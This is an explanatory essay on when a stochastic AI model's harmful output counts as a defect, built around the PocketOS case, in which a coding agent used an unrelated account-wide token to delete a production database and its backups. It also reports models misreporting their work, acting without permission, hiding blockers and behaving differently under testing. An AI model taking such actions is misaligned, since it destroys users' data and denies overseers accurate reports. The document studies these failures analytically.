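# When an unexpected output from a stochastic AI model counts as a defect in law and engineering

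## A database deleted against instructions, and the words used to classify it

A stochastic model is a program that draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are stochastic models. Their makers train them to follow instructions, and they mostly do, but the makers also expect some outputs to break an instruction or cause harm. Engineers and lawyers already use the words "fault", "malfunction", "failure" and "defect" for products that go wrong. Those terms developed around machine parts, bottled drinks and conventional software, where someone could usually identify the broken part or the wrong line of code. But a stochastic model can produce an output nobody wanted while running exactly as its maker built it.

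Whether an unexpected output from a stochastic AI model counts as a defect can determine who pays for the loss, and whether the maker has to change the product or report the event to an authority. Safety engineers, courts and regulators do not all use the same test, and the answer depends largely on what they compare the output with. An event from April 2026 provides a concrete example for those comparisons.

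### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that its output can run as commands, deleted the company's production database, the live one containing customers' records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, hosted the database.

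Most of what the public knows comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API (the interface through which programs control the service), calling the volumeDelete operation on a storage volume.

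The volume held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which by Crane's account Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could then find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct them from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

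Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and its reply quoted two rules. One forbade guessing, in capitals and with an expletive. The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests from the user. Crane writes that these rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt (the text a vendor places before every conversation) and the project's own rules.

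The second rule, read literally, covers only git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and its examples are a forced push and a hard reset. The deletion was a call to a cloud provider's API, not a git command. Most people would still call it an instruction violation, meaning an action that breaks an instruction the model had received and its makers meant it to follow. But they would be relying on the obvious purpose of the git rule, or on the ban on guessing, which is so broad that almost any mistake breaks it.

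### What others confirmed

Railway confirmed the core of the story. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that an AI agent found a token on the customer's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume. The request had valid credentials, and the API executed it. At the time, deletions through the API were immediate and could not be undone, whereas deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

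The two sides disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens exist, the narrowest limited to one environment of one project, and that this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He also concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. Both accounts can be roughly true. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but Crane apparently did not know that he could create one.

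The backups were in better shape than Crane feared. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion cascaded to the backup records and made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies against disasters. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the company restored the data within about 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore an outage of about 30 hours and a great deal of emergency work, less than the first headlines suggested.

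Even though Railway's API is ordinary deterministic software, its documentation did not match the chief executive's idea of how it should work. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who had removed the wrong volume with the same operation asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and quoted the documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Yet according to Crane, Cooper's first response to the PocketOS deletion was that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". A week after the incident, Railway announced a fix in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that keeps volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours.

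Much less information is available about the model itself. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and neither company has published logs of the session. Futurism pointed out that Crane's account depends heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, which is not wholly reliable. The same issue came up on Hacker News, where Crane posted the story as jeremyccrane under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter argued that a model asked for its reasons afterwards can only compose plausible ones from whatever text the session has recorded. Others replied that this text often includes reasoning the model wrote before it acted, so its explanation may have a real basis.

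The agent's statement is fair evidence of which rules were in the model's input, since a model can copy those out, but poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Its contrite tone is not evidence of much either. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, another Claude agent blames a deletion on its "own carelessness" in nearly the same tone.

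Crane wrote on 25 April that the company had contacted legal counsel. Press coverage over the following days mentions no claim against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Once the data was back, Tom's Hardware quoted Crane proposing to work with Railway on its tooling. Since there is no judgment to check against, any legal label for the event is an argument about how a test would apply.

### How a model arrives at a command

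A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is all the text so far: the system prompt, the user's request, the files it has opened, the results of earlier commands. From that input it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A separate step, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws one token at random according to them. The program appends the token to the text and starts again. $T$ is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at $T = 0$ the sampler by convention just takes that token every time. The request that deleted the PocketOS database was a string of tokens that came out of a loop like this one.

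In an invented case, a model has only two possible continuations, "ask the user" and "delete the volume", each treated as a single token. If asking scores 4 and deleting scores 0, the model deletes in about 1.8% of runs at $T = 1$, about 0.03% at $T = 0.5$, and none at $T = 0$. If a small change in the surrounding text makes deleting score 1 point higher than asking, the model deletes in 73% of runs at $T = 1$ and in all of them at $T = 0$.

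Switching off the randomness removed the error in one situation and made it certain in the other. At $T = 0$, the same input nearly always gives the same output, so an engineer can reproduce a bad output and study it. Small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change the result when the top scores are close. This repeatability is useful, but it covers only identical input, and renaming one file shifts the scores.

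One Hacker News commenter argued that a language model can produce any sequence of tokens, so it will eventually produce a destructive command unless something outside the model blocks it. Another replied that the usual settings rule out most sequences. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. The reply is correct about those settings, but they discard only improbable tokens, so they don't stop a harmful command that the context has made probable.

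Nobody has published reruns of the PocketOS session, and the public accounts don't show whether the deletion was a one-in-a-hundred-thousand output or what Opus 4.6 would do most of the time with that input. The classification depends on which it was, because a rare output resembles one bad unit off a production line, while a likely one resembles a flaw in every unit.

Sampling also explains why a rule in a prompt differs from a rule in code. Railway's 48-hour delay is a coded rule, so the same instructions run regardless of who calls the operation or why, and the data stays recoverable. A prompt rule is more input text. It has an effect because training has adjusted the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine the scores) so that "never do this" in the input usually lowers the score of doing it. The effect can be strong, but no code guarantees it. Crane likewise concluded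 that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

Crane also cites an earlier Cursor incident, from December 2025, in which an agent ran commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of the Cursor team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Cursor markets Plan Mode as limiting the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. If code enforces that limit, a programmer can find and fix the mistake in the code. But when an agent breaks a rule in its prompt, there is no corresponding line of code to fix. The vendor can instead reword the rule, train the model further, or build a coded barrier around the model.

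### Looking for the fault

Engineers who study dependable computing have a standard vocabulary for this kind of search. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For example, if a programmer types the wrong variable name in a billing program, that mistake is a fault, which lies dormant until the line runs. The line then stores a wrong total, which is an error. The failure occurs when a customer receives a wrong invoice.

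The failure at PocketOS is clear. The error is a little harder to locate, but one can place it where the agent, in its working text, treated the volume as part of staging. The fault is harder still to identify. As far as anyone knows, the code that computes the scores did its arithmetic correctly, the sampler drew from the distribution as designed, and the weights were the ones training had produced.

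One answer is to call the weights the fault. They gave too much probability to a deletion in that context, and this tendency lay dormant until a credential problem in staging activated it. I don't think this is wrong, exactly, but "too much" needs a threshold, and the weights do not define one. An engineer can check a line of ordinary code against the specification, the statement of what the product is meant to do, and identify it as mistaken, but individual weights have no specifications of their own.

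The word "adjudged" in the definition implies that finding a fault involves deciding where to stop tracing causes back. In the same vocabulary, one component's failure can be a fault for the larger system around it. For PocketOS's infrastructure, the agent's command is an external fault. The over-powerful token and the API operation without an undo are vulnerabilities, which are internal faults that let an external one do harm. The forum thread from 13 April supports that reading, since it describes the same operation destroying the wrong volume and doesn't mention an agent. Railway has since repaired the API operation and the handling of backups, which didn't require anyone to settle what, if anything, was wrong with the model.

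Some other deletions are easier to classify because they result from a specific fault that can be identified and corrected. Fortune (2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when it began to destroy the live site and a database holding several years of course material. The root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation with a wrong record of what was real and what was safe to delete.

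The 2004 vocabulary also allows the conclusion that the model did not fail when it deleted the database. Correct service depends on what the system is for, and the specification is the usual written evidence of that. If a model's specification allows for a small rate of broken instructions, one deletion may be in-specification behaviour, meaning behaviour within what the specification permits, including its error rate.

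### The legal words

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the event as an "AI Incident" because harm occurred. The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. Using that label requires no opinion about fault, whereas "malfunction" does, since it means a failure to perform as intended or specified, though each legal regime words this differently. "Defect" is a narrower term still, for the legal finding that a product falls short of the standard a given body of law sets for it. A product can be defective even when it works as its designers planned.

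US courts sort product defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect is a flaw in the design that every unit shares. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

US courts use two main tests for design defects, depending on the state and sometimes the type of case. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if the harm a reasonable alternative would have avoided outweighs the cost of that alternative.

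The European Union uses a single test instead of the categories. Under its Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers software and AI, and it imposes strict liability, so the injured person need not prove carelessness.

In contract law, a warranty is a promise about the product that the seller makes expressly or the law implies. The seller is in breach if the product does not match that promise, whether or not the product is dangerous. Software vendors' standard terms often disclaim many of these warranties.

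All of these tests raise two questions. One is whether to judge a single output or the whole model. On its own, the PocketOS deletion looks like the cracked bottle, a result that nobody designed. But it is also one observation of a disposition that every copy of Opus 4.6 shares, and should be considered along with all the sessions in which the agent left the database alone.

The other question is whether to judge the deletion by the maker's intention, the user's expectation or a promised rate. Presumably neither Anthropic nor Cursor intended an agent to delete a customer's production data. Crane expected to be safe from this. He told Leib "I thought we were protected", and he had read Cursor's documentation, which by his account describes guardrails that "can stop" commands destructive to production systems, though that wording does not promise that they will. None of the published accounts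 gives a figure from Cursor or Anthropic for how often the agent might break a rule and still count as working.

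## What a model's specification says, and how a violation rate is measured

Calling the PocketOS deletion a departure requires naming what the agent departed from. A machinist's drawing gives a shaft's diameter and a tolerance, which is how far from that diameter a good shaft may be. Several texts could similarly serve as a language model's specification, and most of them state an aim the developer is working towards or a rule the model should follow. The violation rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which the model breaks an instruction. An acceptable violation rate would be the equivalent of the tolerance, but developers mostly don't state one.

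### Aims, rules and missing tolerances

One candidate for a model's specification is a behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a developer sets out how its models should act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the document as partly a description of current behaviour and partly a target, usually up to three months ahead. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its hard rules. OpenAI publishes the text partly so that people can tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

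OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the text. It can also teach something that contradicts the text. No training covers every situation that comes up in real use. And a model can learn to produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in a new situation. OpenAI calls only the contradictory training "a serious bug" and seems to regard the rest as limits it expects. The same violation could therefore be a bug or a known limitation, depending on how the model acquired the tendency, and a single output doesn't show which.

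A specification can also change while the models stay the same. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* still calls it a description of "how we want our models to behave". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. The principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions moved from root level, the level of the hard rules, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Publishing that edit changed no model's weights, but an agent that carelessly wiped a volume would have broken a hard rule on 28 October and a default two days later.

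Under OpenAI's side-effects guidance, the model has to balance four considerations against finishing the task quickly and well: minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions proportionate to the objective, avoiding bad surprises, and favouring reversible approaches. The PocketOS deletion went against all four, but the agent ran on Claude, so OpenAI's document doesn't govern it.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published in January 2026. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it uses the text in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it also sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, which presumably do not include a small company's database. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current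 models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic therefore expected some error when it wrote the constitution, but it gives no number for how much it accepts.

The nearest thing to a plain rule is a prompt. A user who types "never" allows no exceptions, but that doesn't mean the vendor has agreed to a violation rate of zero. The Model Spec partly connects the user's rule to the vendor's commitments. In it, OpenAI tells its models to obey applicable instructions from developers and users, so an agent that breaks a user's rule also departs from OpenAI's document. But *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) quotes the clause as "must strive to follow all applicable instructions", which sounds more like a duty to try than a guaranteed result. At PocketOS, some of the rules may have come from Cursor's own system prompt. If so, Crane has a better argument that they were part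 of what Cursor meant its product to do.

Crane bought Cursor, which is more than a model. OpenAI says its specification describes the model and not the whole product, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already warned that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. For the product, a customer has the documentation, which contract law may treat as a promise. Cursor's line about guardrails that "can stop" destructive commands doesn't give the rate at which they do so. Marketing is vaguer still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", but a model could rank above all others and still break instructions every day.

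System cards, the reports on safety testing that developers publish with their models, contain violation rates that the developer measured. If a card shows violations in 2% of test runs, a reader still doesn't know whether 3% would have stopped the release. Some industrial safety standards do set a maximum tolerated rate of dangerous failures in advance.

### What developers and outside testers have measured

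Guo and Wolfe tested how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They used language models to help write 596 short conversations, each designed to test one clause. In one, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Any reply except one haiku fails. A grader model scores each reply from 1 to 7. Because the grader is also stochastic, Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores and count a median of 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

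Every model in that test broke at least one clause, so all of them would be outside their specifications if one broken clause were enough. But the percentages don't measure how often models violate their specifications in real use. Guo and Wolfe didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often people have them, so an extra haiku counts as much as a dangerous answer. They also excluded agents with tools, leaving those to other tests.

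Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in conditions closer to real use. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. Grader models then counted replies in 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same count on real traffic. One category is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about once in 2,800. These figures leave out business accounts, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), so they don't cover sessions like the PocketOS agent's.

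Models with the same accuracy score can also differ in how consistently they answer. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 97 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always gets the same three questions wrong and the rest right. The second has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each try. If a tester counts a question as passed only after five correct answers in a row, the first model still scores 97%, while the second averages about 86%, because $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$.

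Testing each question only once cannot distinguish these two models. Likewise, a customer who has seen an agent handle a credential problem correctly once cannot tell from that how often it would handle the same problem incorrectly.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for factual errors. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, a model that knew almost everything and guessed at the rest would have a high rate despite rarely being wrong.

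### Why language models guess

If some error is unavoidable, it seems odd to call it a departure from anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that supports part of this. A hallucination is a plausible false statement. They begin with a task that looks easier than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do that task after a fashion: call the statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would be good at this test. So where valid statements are hard to tell from errors, the model must also write errors. In symbols,

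$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the threshold test misjudges statements when half are valid and half are random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Erroneous statements usually far outnumber valid ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probability the model gives to a set of statements and how often they occur.

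Birthdays are a good example because a person's name doesn't reveal the date, so a model can only learn it from the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, because that training tends to make $\delta$ small.

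Developers then train the base model further, and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose that a test announce a confidence level $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

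$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right does better to decline.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so the argument does not show that a product must hallucinate. Developers can therefore reduce guessing by training a model to decline when it is unsure. A model that declines often is less useful, so the error rate looks more like a result of how developers balance the two than something unavoidable.

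The theorem is about false statements and doesn't cover broken instructions, but the point about scoring applies fairly well to the PocketOS agent. Stopping to ask Crane would have been its equivalent of "I don't know". A developer whose training or tests give credit for finished tasks but none for a sensible question rewards an agent for guessing that a volume belongs to staging. It is not public whether Anthropic or Cursor scored agents that way.

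In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that, in legal research, a model's output can flip from sound analysis to invented cases at a step that can be calculated in advance. Their calculation uses a single attention head, which is one of the many components a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens. It also uses four vectors that they assigned to types of content, including one for falsehood. This is weak evidence about a commercial model. They want to establish that fabrication is foreseeable, but a measured error rate establishes that without this calculation.

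### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a tester runs a model $n$ times and sees no violation. The true rate $p$ need not be zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Applied to a model with a million uses a day, it gives these figures:

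| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 violations a day in a model used a million times daily. A tester who ran 10,000 trials on that model would have a 37% chance of seeing no violations. Even a perfect score on Guo and Wolfe's 596 conversations would be consistent with a violation rate of about 0.5%.

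The violation rate also depends on what counts as one use. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, a session of 200 calls has about a 2% chance of at least one.

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. Suppose an agent meets a broken credential and a stray token in one session out of 1,000, deletes something important in 10% of those sessions, and never does so otherwise. Its real violation rate is 1 in 10,000. A test suite that lacks such sessions will show no violations, whether it runs 30,000 trials or 30 million. A suite made only of such sessions will show a rate of 10%. Both results are correct for their own prompts, but neither is the rate that customers will experience. The example is plausible, since Williams and colleagues remark that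 unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, and a credential mismatch set off the PocketOS agent.

Models can also distinguish tests from real work. Williams and colleagues had a detector model sort GPT-5.2's sessions, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models as agents on long tasks that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the worry that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the score substantially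 in the other. So a test can overstate a violation rate as well as understate it, and a developer needs data from real use to find out which.

Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from real conversations, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns and later measured at 35.2, about 20 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

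Errors that cluster weaken the bound in another way. A tester may reach 30,000 trials by running 300 prompts 100 times each. If reruns of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, those trials contain much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones. A standard correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of reruns per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594, and the highest plausible rate rises from 0.01% to roughly 0.5%. At temperature zero, where reruns nearly always agree, they are worth little more than the 300 prompts.

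In real use, clustering means the 100 daily violations won't be spread evenly. If a popular hosting service starts returning a strange error message, thousands of agents can end up with the same bad context on the same afternoon. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts during that time may account for some of the difference.

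Developers hold most of the data that would settle these questions. OpenAI concedes on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations because they are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with users' consent. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. An outside expert could therefore use WildChat to make a rough estimate for a chatbot, but it would be little help with a coding agent that has found a cloud token.

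### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI releases models that don't fully meet the Model Spec, so it must use some other standard to decide when a model is good enough. Part of that standard became visible in September 2026, when the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the shortfall was in safety. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

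That last tendency closely resembles what happened at PocketOS, where an agent took a token from an unrelated file and used it without asking. OpenAI withheld the whole model because of this tendency, relying on its own tests rather than waiting for a customer to lose data. The failure was in the model's disposition, and individual outputs were evidence of it. Zeff also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help, which may partly be a useful effect of the same tendency.

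Jain described the shortfall relative to the previous model. That standard more or less accepts whatever violation rate the previous model had, and OpenAI doesn't treat every regression as disqualifying. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on "Blocker Deception". The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI released the new models and added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. The tolerance OpenAI set for itself lies somewhere between those two decisions, and its customers had no part in agreeing to it.

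## How safety standards treat harm when nothing has broken

Engineers who design railway signals or emergency shutdown systems for refineries set the tolerated rate of dangerous failures before they build anything. Their basic reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is its counterpart for road vehicles. Both cover harm caused by system failures. ISO later added ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by vehicles that are working as designed. This is much closer to the case of a language model that breaks a rule although its hardware and code are working correctly.

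### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 sorts failures into two groups. A random hardware failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks at a time nobody can predict, as when a relay sticks. Manufacturers with records of thousands of relays can estimate how often this happens. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or something similar will eliminate it. Replacing a part with an identical one therefore doesn't cure it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the ISO and IEC report TR 5469, reproduces IEC 61508's definition of systematic failure.

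Safety standards treat all software failures as systematic, because a program doesn't wear out, and if it fails on an input once, it will fail on it every time. So engineers calculate a probability of failure for the hardware but rely on a development process with reviews, coding rules and documented tests for the software.

How strict the process has to be depends on the safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL applies to a safety function, which is something a system does to keep equipment in a safe state, like closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 has four levels, each with a band for the average rate of dangerous failures:

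| Level | Per demand, if needed at most once a year | Per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

Railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4 for its critical functions, according to Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*.

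As an example, take a shutdown valve in a refinery that sticks open, without anyone noticing, at a rate $\lambda$ of once per million hours. Technicians test it once a year, so the interval $\tau$ between tests is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is stuck is zero. It rises to about 0.9% just before the next test, and the average is half of that:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

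PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. A value of 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 band. With monthly tests the average falls to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band. A full assessment would add the pressure sensor and the controller. But $\lambda$ does not account for a programmer giving the controller the wrong pressure limit. With that mistake, the valve will stay open when it should shut, however often technicians test the valve itself.

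*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics has a place in software safety, although some engineers have concluded otherwise because every software failure has a definite cause. A program may always fail on a certain input, but that input can arrive at random, so the failures arrive at random too. A low failure rate is hard to demonstrate, however. By the rule of three, showing that a function meets the hourly limit for SIL 4 would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single unit. This is largely why engineers fall back on evidence about the development process.

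ISO 26262 also separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. It has its own safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Importantly for AI, it assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended.

### A car that brakes for a bridge

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a steel bridge just over the crest of a hill, with the sun low behind the bridge. The software mistakes the bridge for a stationary lorry and brakes hard, and the driver behind runs into the car. The camera, radar and brakes all worked, and the software ran as its designers wrote it. ISO 26262 would cover the braking if a corroded connector had caused it, but here there was no fault of the kind the standard addresses.

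ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the intended function that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. It can be a gap in the specification, if nobody specified what the car should do about bridges over a crest, or a limit in performance, if the software can't reliably tell a bridge from a lorry. A triggering condition is the circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour, here the combination of the crest, the steel and the low sun. Triggering conditions can also include foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system is steering.

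The published draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), defines insufficient specifications and triggering conditions in terms of each other. A specification is insufficient if it leads to hazardous behaviour "in combination with one or more triggering conditions". Until someone establishes that it can lead to such behaviour, engineers may call it only a potential insufficiency.

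ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 addresses departures from the intended function, and a team that looks only for departures won't find a danger in the function itself. Between the draft and the final edition, ISO added a line to its table of hazards that assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448.

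The team developing the car then sorts the situations it might meet into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them:

| Area | Example | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known, not hazardous | The car ignores a bridge on a flat road at noon | Confirms it by testing |
| Known, hazardous | Tests have shown that the car brakes for a bridge over a crest at sunset | Improves the function or restricts its use |
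| Unknown, hazardous | The car would also brake for some signs in fog, but nobody has tried it | Searches for such cases and estimates how likely they are |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The car would handle an untested roundabout well | Nothing urgent |

Development should shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas, but the unknown one never disappears. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes the aim as reducing the remaining risk to "a reasonable minimum". The developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown dangerous one.

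The developer decides what is sufficient by setting an acceptance criterion. One example in ISO's draft is a limit of one accident per a certain number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind, which drivers already know how to handle. If the criterion for false emergency braking were one event per million kilometres, a fleet of a million cars that each travel 10,000 kilometres a year could brake without cause 10,000 times a year and still meet it.

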